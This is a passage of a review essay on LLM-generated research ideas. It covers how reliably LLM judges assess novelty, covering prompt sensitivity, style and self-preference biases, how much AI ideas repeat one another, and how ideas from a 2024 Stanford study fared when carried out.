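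Developers use LLM judges to score ideation systems, for example to show that a new system's ideas are more novel than an older one's. They also use judges inside the systems to choose which ideas to keep, as Si and colleagues did with their tournament. A flawed judge gives misleading scores, and when it is used inside a system, this changes which ideas people see. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with real novelty and at 0.6 with confident writing, and all three roughly follow a bell curve. The top-scoring idea out of 200 will then be, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in novelty but about 1.6 above it in confident writing.

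### One sentence about reviewers

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, by Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, is the most systematic test of these judges so far. It compares their judgments with reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 identified passages where reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a doctoral student who checked 50 of them agreed with the model on 47. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. Papers in the less novel group had the opposite record, with disputed originality, ratings in the bottom tenth and a rejection. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, without experimental results.

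Another set pairs the same 154 novel abstracts with 154 ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed the model's ideas were less novel than the human ones because it received only the name of a research area and had one attempt at each idea.

The six judges were GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all well behind today's best models. Sternlicht and colleagues started from one standard set-up and changed one design choice at a time, such as the prompt, the reasoning effort or the format of the ideas. In the standard pairwise test, a judge compared each pair of ideas six times, three times in each order, and the idea it chose more often won. An even split counted as a failure.

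The judges were right on 74% to 84% of pairs of human ideas. That is not very impressive, since the papers in each pair came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings. A judge that could recognize good papers but not novel ones could also have done well.

The results for pairs with a generated idea depended heavily on the prompt. The standard prompt defines novelty and warns against crediting trivial combinations of known methods. A shorter prompt states that reviewers for a top AI conference judged one idea novel and the other not, and asks which one they judged novel. A second version of the shorter prompt omits the reviewers and asks which idea is novel, while a third states that the reviewers judged one idea "more novel" than the other. The table shows the judges' accuracy, partly calculated from the published scores and tie rates.

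| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers judged one novel | Which is novel? | Reviewers judged one more novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 92% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 100% | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 79% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 82% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 94% | 41% | 60% |

Removing the sentence about reviewers (and the word "judged" from the question) lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 93.5% to 40.9%. On human pairs, the same change lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, so a developer who tested the judge on human papers would have had little warning of the larger drop.

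It is surprising that the sentence helps so much, since it doesn't say which idea the reviewers liked. It may lead the judge to look for the text that resembles an accepted conference paper, which is easier than judging novelty. Opus 4.6's perfect score fits this explanation, since reviewers rarely agree with each other that well. Writing style can't be the whole reason, because the gap grew when Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short statement of purpose and mechanism. GPT-5.4 then scored 90% with the sentence and 22% without it. But the content of an idea could also reveal whether it came from an accepted paper.

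GPT-5.4's verdicts are unstable whether or not generated ideas are less novel. The two prompts' results differ by 52.6 points on the same 154 pairs, and GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 86 of them. Two different verdicts on a pair can't both be right about which idea is more novel. One prompt asks about the reviewers' opinion and the other about the idea, and reviewers can be wrong, but someone who wanted to measure novelty could reasonably have chosen either prompt.

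Changing the prompt can also reverse the ranking of the judges. Sternlicht and colleagues scored judges of single ideas by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a judge finds most of the ideas in a category and is usually right when it puts one there. On human ideas, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 80.5 to 66.6 with the standard prompt, but GPT-5.4 led by 76.6 to 73.9 when the warnings about trivial novelty were removed.

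This is a problem for papers that use an LLM judge to compare two ideation systems. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas by Opus 4.5 with ideas by Sonnet 4.5, and ideas by GPT-5.4 with ideas by GPT-5.1. Changing the prompt changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38% of its comparisons under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt in which reviewers judged one idea novel. The GPT judges' results moved by at most 7 points.

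### Were the generated ideas really less novel?

Unlike the instability, the accuracy figures depend on the assumption about generated ideas. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. Opus 4.6 had got 25 of these pairs wrong, which made those 25 the most likely to contradict the assumption. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

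Such complete agreement is unusual, given how little the Stanford reviewers agreed. The comparison may have been easy, since it set some of the conference's best papers against a single attempt by an older model. The Stanford study set heavily selected AI ideas against quickly written human ones, so the two results don't conflict. But the professor may have recognized the generated text. The professor also followed the same instructions as the judges, under which a pipeline of familiar parts is not usually novel. With one expert and 30 pairs, the assumption could be wrong for up to about 10% of similar pairs. It would be less safe for ideas from stronger models.

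### Do retrieval and longer reasoning help?

Lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced the judges' performance by at most 7 points and usually had no clear effect.

Retrieval did not work much better. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges abstracts of five related papers for each idea. On pairs with a generated idea, this raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 63% to 79%, but Opus 4.6 stayed at 86% and GPT-5.4 fell from 78% to 73%.

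When judging single ideas, GPT-5.4 got 22 verdicts wrong with the abstracts that it had gotten right without them. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten of these. One human paper combined two known ways of comparing probability distributions, and its reviewers had praised the combination. GPT-5.4 first called it a "genuinely new synthesis". When given papers on each part, it called the same idea a direct combination of existing ingredients.

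The opposite also happened with a generated idea called ChemoSense, which proposed learning representations of taste and smell by linking them to images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first dismissed it as a broad mixture of known components, but rated it novel after finding that none of the five papers it read covered the whole idea. The prompt had told it to judge novelty relative to the papers provided, which probably made it less likely to use knowledge from its training.

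A stronger search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the web without limit, reached a macro-F1 of 78 on the set with generated ideas, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and at ten times the cost. However, Sternlicht and colleagues don't report a score for GPT-5.6 Sol without search, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

The study also tested two dedicated judges, the Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's judge. Four of the study's six authors had helped build the Idea Novelty Checker. The cheapest simple prompt beat both systems by 8 to 29 points of macro-F1 and cost up to 32 times less. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of novelty. The simple prompts specified the standard of a top conference, while the Idea Novelty Checker uses a more generous definition and did much worse at recognizing ideas that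 were not novel. With GPT-5.4, the AI Scientist's judge instead missed most of the novel ideas.

### Good reasons, poor verdicts

A language model's explanation of a novelty judgment can sound like an expert's even when the judgment is wrong. Schopf and Färber built the RINoBench benchmark from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still scored novelty separately. They kept only papers whose reviewers differed by no more than one point, and converted the average scores to a five-point scale. Seven models then scored 277 of the ideas and explained their scores, given the titles and abstracts of related papers.

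The best model, GPT-5, mentioned about 90% of the experts' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. It almost never made a claim that the idea or the related papers didn't support. But its macro-F1 was only 17.2, and no model gave a 1, the lowest score, to any of the 15 ideas that deserved it. The models mostly gave 3s and 4s.

These results are no better than simple guessing. Given the mix of scores in the test set, picking scores at random would produce a macro-F1 of about 18.5. Giving every idea a 3 would produce an average error of 0.86 points, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5. The models might still rank ideas in roughly the right order while giving them the wrong scores, but these statistics don't test that directly.

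Matching the experts' reasons is also easier than it sounds. For every ten points the experts made about earlier work, GPT-5 added about twelve valid points of its own. A list that long is likely to include most of what an expert would mention, but deciding which points matter is harder. The measurement also relied on LLMs to merge the reviewers' comments into one explanation and check the overlap.

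Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, tested the written comments directly, using 1,684 papers from the EMNLP 2023 conference. The models read the sentences in which authors said what was new and wrote positive, neutral and negative comments. GPT-4o's comments covered only 23% of the points that human reviewers had made about novelty. To see whether the models were too kind or too harsh, Wu and colleagues compared the proportions of each type of comment:

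correctness = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − tᵢ|

Here, p is the share of the model's comments that are of one type, and t is the same share for the reviewers' comments. If 60% of the reviewers' comments are positive, 10% neutral and 30% negative, and the model's shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the score is 0.8. GPT-4o scored 0.70 and wrote too few negative comments. SEA-S, a model trained on peer reviews, scored 0.72 and wrote too many.

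A model could praise everything the reviewers criticized and still score 1 on this measure if the proportions matched. NovBench also has a relevance measure that gives higher scores to comments that stay close to the authors' own claims. Human reviewers scored 2.8 out of 5 on it, below GPT-4o's 3.7. NovBench therefore tests how much models write like reviewers more than how well they judge novelty.

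### A preference for narrow questions

LLM judges sometimes agree with each other but disagree with experts. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) studied research questions, which are simpler to compare than full proposals. They used LLMs to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 computer-science papers addressed. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored the questions.

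The study compared the best of a model's five questions with the authors' single question, which favours the model. When the two judges scored each question on its own, both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases. When they saw the questions side by side, this rose to 49%.

Two experts then compared 50 pairs without knowing who had written which question. The table shows which question each evaluator considered less obvious.

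| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The first expert's preference is too strong to be chance, though the second's could be. The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. So Sinhahajari and colleagues instead asked the LLM judges how closely each research question was tied to a single earlier paper, dataset or measure. This time the judges favoured the authors' questions in 82% and 90% of pairs.

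The new verdicts matched the first expert's choices in 72% to 76% of pairs and the second's in 46% to 50%. Sinhahajari and colleagues see this as strong agreement, but always choosing the authors' question would have matched both experts more often, in 78% and 56% of pairs. Asking about narrowness corrected the judges' overall preference but did not help them identify the pairs in which an expert preferred GPT-5.5's question.

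A further experiment suggests that a system that kept only the questions such a judge scored highest would tend to discard broader ones. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictions from the prompt for writing questions, Gemini's questions became about as broad as the authors', but its own originality scores for them fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. Breadth alone was not enough for the experts, who still preferred the authors' questions to the new ones.

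### Biases and remedies

Some judges favour an idea because of its position in the prompt. Comparing each pair once in each order stops position from deciding the winner, because a judge that always chose the first idea would produce only ties. In the test by Sternlicht and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 tied on 54% of pairs that included a generated idea, and Opus 4.6 on only 6.5%. Some of these ties come from random variation between calls, and repeating each order three times reduced Sonnet 4.5's ties to 35%.

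Length seems to matter less. In Ideation Arena, Chen and colleagues found that when LLM judges picked a winner, they chose the longer proposal 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the judge. Some of the longer proposals may have been better.

To test the effect of style, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took ideas from 600 papers and had an LLM produce 15 versions of each. Some were wordier, more confident or more insistent on their novelty. Others were "hollow", with the supporting substance removed, or contained flawed logic. The rewriting changed which ideas came out on top even when the substance was supposed to be the same. Their measure of style bias simplifies to

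style bias = average of |score of restyled idea − score of plain paraphrase|

Ordinary judges had a style bias of 0.566. This figure includes random variation in the scores and may also reflect content added in the wordier versions. The judges also did poorly at recognizing substance, giving the better version a higher score in only 50% of pairs. They scored a good idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language only 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures in both tests.

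Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to identify the style of each text and warn the judge not to reward it. The two success rates rose to 76% and 90%, while style bias fell only slightly, to 0.501. The warnings therefore improved the judge's detection of substance more than they reduced its bias toward style. The style model learned to recognize the kinds of restyling used in the benchmark, so it may be less useful on ordinary proposals.

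Evidence about cues of authority is more limited. The sentence about reviewers had a large effect, but it didn't link their approval to either idea. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own or as another's can bias the verdict in either direction. Removing names and affiliations from proposals is an easy precaution.

Even without labels, a model may favour its own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* describes earlier research in which models better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. For research ideas, the effect varies between models. *IdeaScientist* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B had almost no preference for ideation systems built on models from its own family, while Claude 4.8 had a larger one. In the figures from Sternlicht and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 showed little sign of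 favouring itself. It preferred its own idea to the human one in 25% of pairs, while GPT-5.1 preferred Sonnet 4.5's idea in 30%. Using a judge from a different family is still sensible, but it doesn't remove a general preference for AI ideas. Gemini, for instance, strongly favoured GPT-5.5's questions.

Explicit criteria seem to help models judge generated ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted the warnings about trivial novelty, every judge became about 6 to 21 points less accurate on pairs that included a generated idea. However, the warnings tell the judge to distrust combinations of familiar methods, and generated ideas may often look like such combinations. If some of those combinations are really new, the warnings would lead the judge to underrate them.

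Even with these remedies, a single prompt is not trustworthy. Anyone comparing ideation systems could use several reasonable prompts and more than one judge, and report how much the result changes. They should also test the judge on generated ideas that experts have rated, because a judge that does well on human papers may not do well on generated ideas.

### When do LLM judges match experts?

The most favourable evidence comes from *IdeaScientist*, in which two experts scored the quality of 50 proposals from nine systems. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. The three best LLM judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, so these judges appear to have done as well as a human.

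But an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert's scores, which makes it easier to match. If a third expert correlated with each of the first two at 0.56, the correlation with their average would be

0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

The best judges therefore scored slightly below what would be expected of another expert, though with 50 proposals the difference could easily be due to chance. The proposals also came from nine different systems, so they may vary a lot in quality, which would make them easier to rank than several good proposals from one system.

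Ideation Arena may show that LLM judges match experts' choices better than individual experts do. The 14 judges that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with experts on overall quality between 60% and 73% of the time, while experts who judged the same pair agreed with each other only 57% of the time. The two figures may cover different pairs or treat ties differently. But a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other if it reflects their shared preferences without their individual quirks. The LLM judges were weakest on feasibility, where a proposal can sound plausible but have a flawed method.

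Both results concern overall quality, which a judge can predict without being able to tell whether an idea is new. On the TASTE benchmark, where one model wrote all the proposals, even the best LLM judge agreed with the chosen expert preferences less often than other researchers did.

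## How much do AI-generated ideas repeat one another?

A judge who scores ideas one at a time can't notice that a system keeps returning the same one. Suppose a model answers a thousand requests with a thousand versions of one clever proposal. Reviewers who each read a single version might all give it 8 out of 10 for novelty, but the model has produced only one idea. Repetition matters most to people who generate many ideas and keep the best, because extra requests help only if they return something different.

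### Counting distinct ideas

In the 2024 Stanford study, Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 short ideas per topic, then removed duplicates using a similarity threshold of 0.8. Only about 200 ideas per topic were left. Later requests mostly returned duplicates, so asking for more ideas would have added little.

The figure of 200 depends on the threshold. Take four ideas with these similarities:

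| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| B | | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| C | | | 0.70 |

A program goes through the ideas in order and drops any that is too similar to one it has already kept. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, it keeps all four. With 0.8 it drops B and keeps three, with 0.75 it also drops C and keeps two, and with 0.5 it keeps only one. The count also depends on the order. If the program starts with B, a threshold of 0.8 removes both A and C, which leaves two.

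The Vendi Score avoids a threshold by estimating the effective number of different items in a set. It takes the full table of similarities, including each idea's similarity of 1 to itself, and divides every entry by the number of ideas. The eigenvalues λ of that table (which show how the variety is spread over independent directions) then give the score:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Four identical ideas score 1, four with nothing in common score 4, and the four in the example score about 2.0. The score still depends on the embeddings. Ten ideas whose embeddings all have a similarity of 0.7 to each other score only 3.2, even if a reader would call them ten different ideas.

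### The gap between human and AI ideas

Ideas can also be of the same kind without being duplicates. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and LLMs develop from the same earlier work. They used 11,683 recent papers, about half from three machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. The comparison had four steps:

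1. An LLM extracted each paper's main idea and rewrote it as a short proposal with a motivation and a method.
2. An LLM picked four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired the idea. It left out classics, standard tools and any paper without which the authors would probably have had the same idea.
3. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea in the same format.
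4. GPT-5.4-mini gave every idea, human or AI, one label for its motivation and one for its method.

The seven labels for the motivation were a contradiction, a missing explanation, overly narrow assumptions, missing evidence, separate lines of work to connect, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources. The seven for the method were synthesis, extending the scope of earlier work, making it more robust, formal derivation, systematic measurement, building a system, and optimization.

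To measure how evenly a source's ideas were spread over the labels, Chen and colleagues used normalized entropy:

spread = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 7

Here, p is the share of ideas with a given label. The spread is 1 if all seven labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same label.

| Measure | Human ideas | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
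| Synthesis as the main method | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Spread of motivations | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Spread of methods | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human mix of motivations, but 35% of its ideas would need a different label to match that mix. Chen and colleagues also had an LLM reduce each idea to one sentence and looked at the main verb. For two of the models, the verb was "integrate" in 34% of ideas, compared with 2% of human ideas. Human ideas were about ten times as likely to use "replace", usually for changing one specific part of an existing method.

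The task probably encouraged combinations, because it gave a model several papers and asked for one idea based on them. The prompt also described the model as skilled at synthesizing ideas. With more neutral wording, the number of ideas about connecting separate work fell by 10% for Qwen3-8B but rose by 4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The neutral prompt still supplied the papers, whereas the human authors had chosen their own reading and could draw on failed experiments and conversations with colleagues.

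The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, while the AI ideas were first attempts. Reviewers often object to papers that merely combine known techniques, so some human ideas of this kind may be missing from the sample. Two authors checked 150 of GPT-5.4-mini's labels and agreed closely with them (average kappas of 0.84 for motivation and 0.81 for method), but they could see the labels as they judged, which tends to raise agreement. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

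Two models proposed connecting separate work even more often when they received summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Turning on reasoning also raised the share of such ideas, from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found more variety among hypotheses from reasoning models. But they measured similarity of content, and ideas can differ in content while all following the same pattern, such as connecting separate work.

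### Do different models have the same ideas?

In the study by Chen and colleagues, two models given the same papers produced ideas that were more similar to each other (0.83 on average) than to the human idea (0.72 for one model and 0.78 for the other). Consulting several models may therefore do little to reduce repetition.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) popularized the claim that models converge. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

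Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar, even when their ideas differ. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief", for example, are both short metaphors about time. Among answers that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. Heavy repetition is also clear from reading the answers instead of measuring their similarity, as 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 other models compared time to a river.

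People have long favoured that metaphor, and nobody knows how often they would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out, but suspected that an LLM had written most of the answers their paid participants submitted.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on scientific hypotheses. Twelve models read 102 papers in materials science and biology and proposed ways to extend each one. In materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different providers. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one model raised the Vendi Score only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

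Ten hypotheses with a similarity of 0.64 to each other would score about 3.8 no matter how different a scientist found them, so these scores don't mean that ten models had fewer than four ideas between them. To interpret the results, we would need to know how similar ten researchers' hypotheses about the same paper are, which the study didn't measure.

The most likely cause of convergence is post-training, when developers adjust a model to give answers that people prefer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier studies have identified post-training as a cause more consistently than any other factor. People tend to prefer familiar answers, and developers at different companies train on similar preferences.

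### Can the range be widened?

One simple way to reduce repetition is to vary the papers a model reads. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics for *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers. But for four of the five ways of choosing papers, ideas pooled from ten different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than those generated without any. Quality and novelty, as scored by LLM judges, changed only modestly.

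The benefit of adding papers may not last, however. Newer versions of the same models produced more varied ideas without papers, and adding papers slightly reduced their variety on average. The Stanford system also drew ten papers at random for each request, and most of its ideas were still duplicates.

Rewording the request has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one embedding measure of variety. But the effective number of different ideas, as labelled by an LLM, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* that prompts for diversity mostly changed the surface of the text in maths exercises and essay feedback. A test that relies on embeddings alone could therefore count new wording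 as new ideas.

*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) changes how a model searches for ideas. The model first lists the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, then finds a problem in a distant field with the same relations. In one example, an implant that releases a cancer drug corresponds to a leaking underground tank, the drug to the contaminant, and healthy tissue to protected water. The model then looks for methods that solve the distant problem, in this case a groundwater simulation, and proposes them for the original one.

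Shen and colleagues tested this on biomedical problems with three models, collecting 150 solutions per problem. The average Vendi Score was 5.8 when they simply asked for solutions, 8.3 when they asked for solutions from other fields, and about 16 when they used analogies. An LLM judge that consulted the literature rated 2% to 9% of the solutions from the simple request as novel, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 38% of those from other fields and 50% to 69% of those based on analogies. Low figures can still reflect good advice, such as repeatedly recommending AlphaFold for predicting a protein's shape.

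Human raters found the analogy-based solution more novel than one from the other-fields prompt 78% of the time, and considered it a reasonable approach 67% of the time. The researchers also implemented one promising solution for each of four problems, with good results, but they had picked these four, so the results are weak evidence of how well a typical proposal would work. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found more generally that methods that made analogies more varied also made them worse.

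Analogies make ideas more varied in subject, but not necessarily in kind. Each analogy connects two separate fields, and Chen and colleagues found that LLMs already propose such connections too often. A system built on analogies could have a high Vendi Score and still rarely suggest replacing a faulty component or testing a doubtful assumption.

The most encouraging results come from outside science. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared students' and GPT-4's ideas for products costing less than $50. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10% for customers' intention to buy, but they were less varied than the students' ideas. Newer models narrowed this gap. Pooling ideas from several companies' models, asking for step-by-step reasoning and assigning random personas made the AI ideas almost as varied as the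 human ones. Unlike in the Stanford study, the AI kept producing new ideas as the total rose from 100 to 1,000, though it still rarely reached some areas that students had explored.

### Don't researchers cluster too?

People also crowd into popular research areas. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a study of millions of biomedical papers and patents, which found that scientists chose more conservatively as their fields grew, clustering around popular treatments and mechanisms. This is often a sensible career choice, because a popular drug is more likely than a neglected one to work in a new setting, but it makes science as a whole explore less efficiently.

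The human baseline in the study by Chen and colleagues supports part of this reply. In *Nature Communications*, human ideas had a spread of 0.82 for motivations and 0.79 for methods, not far above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.73 and 0.74. The gap was much wider in machine learning, where human ideas had a spread of 0.95 for motivations and 0.97 for methods, compared with Gemini's 0.68 and 0.84.

Comparing one model with thousands of research teams is fair if thousands of researchers are going to consult the same few models, even though a single person asked for 4,000 ideas on one topic would also soon start repeating them. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT had more ideas each, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar things to different users.

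It is less clear whether this is already happening across science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), an analysis of 41.3 million papers, links the use of AI to a 4.63% narrower range of topics. But it also covers tools that predate LLMs, and it attributes the narrowing to a shift towards areas with plenty of data, not to repetitive suggestions.

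Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to see whether the variety of topics changed after ChatGPT arrived. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but that decline began long before ChatGPT, as researchers concentrated on deep learning, and has slowed slightly since 2021. Most of an apparent sharp drop in the health and life sciences after 2022 disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, such as those about licensing and authors' contributions.

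## Do the ideas hold up when they are carried out?

An idea can look new to experts, differ from everything else a system has proposed, and still not work. Testing it usually takes weeks. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas from the 2024 Stanford study, 19 of them written by people and 24 by the AI system.

### Carrying out 43 ideas

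Of the 66 researchers who began the study, 43 finished. Each named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, so nobody could pick the most promising proposal. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the idea. They had three months to program the method, run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. Pay for the researchers and the later reviewers came to roughly $2,900 per idea, more than a hundred times the cost of one expert rating in the 2024 study.

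The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They listed every change they wanted to make, and Si and colleagues checked each one. Si and colleagues stopped and excluded one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent parts of the method. Afterwards, 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished papers and code.

One of the human proposals, for example, aimed to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy would recognize questions on the forbidden topic, a second would answer harmless questions, a third would deflect dangerous ones and a fourth would check the reply. The researcher who carried out the proposal kept this design but used software to optimize the prompts, whereas the proposal had only suggested revising them if the first results were poor. With a small model, Llama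 3 8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 49.5% to 31.7% with the basic prompts and to 24.6% with the optimized ones, which is about what guessing would achieve. A good result therefore depends partly on the person who carries out the idea.

The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the ideas were carried out.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
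|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.049 points for novelty, 1.760 for excitement, 1.879 for effectiveness and 1.976 overall. The human ideas' scores barely changed on the first three measures and fell by 0.628 overall. The difference between the AI and human declines was statistically significant on all four measures.

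The human ideas scored slightly higher on every measure, but none of these leads was statistically significant when each idea counted once. Some were significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but that test overstates the evidence, as it did in 2024. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better. Neither group did well. An effectiveness score of 5 means mixed results, and an overall score of 4 means rejection from a major conference.

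### Why did the AI ideas lose more?

Changes to the experiments don't explain the drop in the AI ideas' scores. Researchers made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea, mostly to datasets, models, measures and the wording of prompts. The AI proposals were somewhat less practical. One called for a dataset that does not exist, and six proposals included evaluations by human raters that the researchers replaced with automatic ones. None of the human ideas had this change. A 2024 reviewer had especially liked one AI proposal's plan to consult native speakers of different languages. The researcher used an LLM judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. But when Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the average losses for AI ideas became slightly larger.

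The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. In 2024, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One considered an AI idea called "Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting" exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and noted, for example, that "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also found problems that the earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned, such as weak comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

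Reviewers scrutinized the human ideas in the same way, but the scores for those ideas fell less. In 2024 reviewers had often described the human ideas as safe, so their initial scores may have been less inflated.

The drop in novelty is harder to explain, because a method doesn't become more like earlier work when it fails. Programming a vaguely described method may have shown that it was a familiar one, as a closer look did with SRUQ. Or disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinions of the whole project. Changes in novelty scores correlated at 0.74 with changes in excitement and 0.43 with changes in effectiveness, which fits either explanation. Some reviewers could read the finished method without its results to help distinguish the two.

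### How strong is the evidence?

The 24 AI ideas randomly chosen to be carried out began 1.17 points ahead of the human ones for expected effectiveness, compared with only 0.3 to 0.4 points in the full 2024 study. Since the ratings are noisy, some of that extra lead would probably have disappeared if new reviewers had rated the same proposals. This could account for up to 0.8 points of the difference in how far effectiveness scores fell after the ideas were carried out, which was 1.83 points more for AI ideas than for human ones. It can't account for the loss in novelty, because the AI ideas' initial novelty lead of 0.87 was about the same as in the full study.

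Most of the second panel's reviewers were not on the first, but a harsher panel would have lowered both groups' scores. The dropouts are a more serious concern. Apart from the researcher with the vague idea, 22 people left for personal reasons. If some of them found it easier to leave because their idea was unpromising, the results omit some of the weakest ideas, perhaps more from one group than the other. The researchers with AI ideas also worked fewer hours, an average of 94 compared with 113, which might have hurt their results, but reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score.

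An idea's score before it was carried out barely predicted its score afterwards. The correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the measure and the group. It would be a mistake to conclude that the first ratings were worthless, because noise in both sets of reviews would hide much of any real relationship. Suppose each review has a reliability of 0.14, the estimate for novelty in the 2024 study. Averages of about 2.4 reviews before and 4.2 after then have reliabilities of roughly 0.28 and 0.41. Even if the two panels agreed perfectly about the ideas' underlying merit, the expected correlation would be only

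√(0.28 × 0.41) ≈ 0.34

With 24 ideas in one group and 19 in the other, the study can't distinguish a correlation of 0.34 from zero.

As with the 2024 ratings, newer models or other fields might give different results.

### Do more innovative methods perform better?

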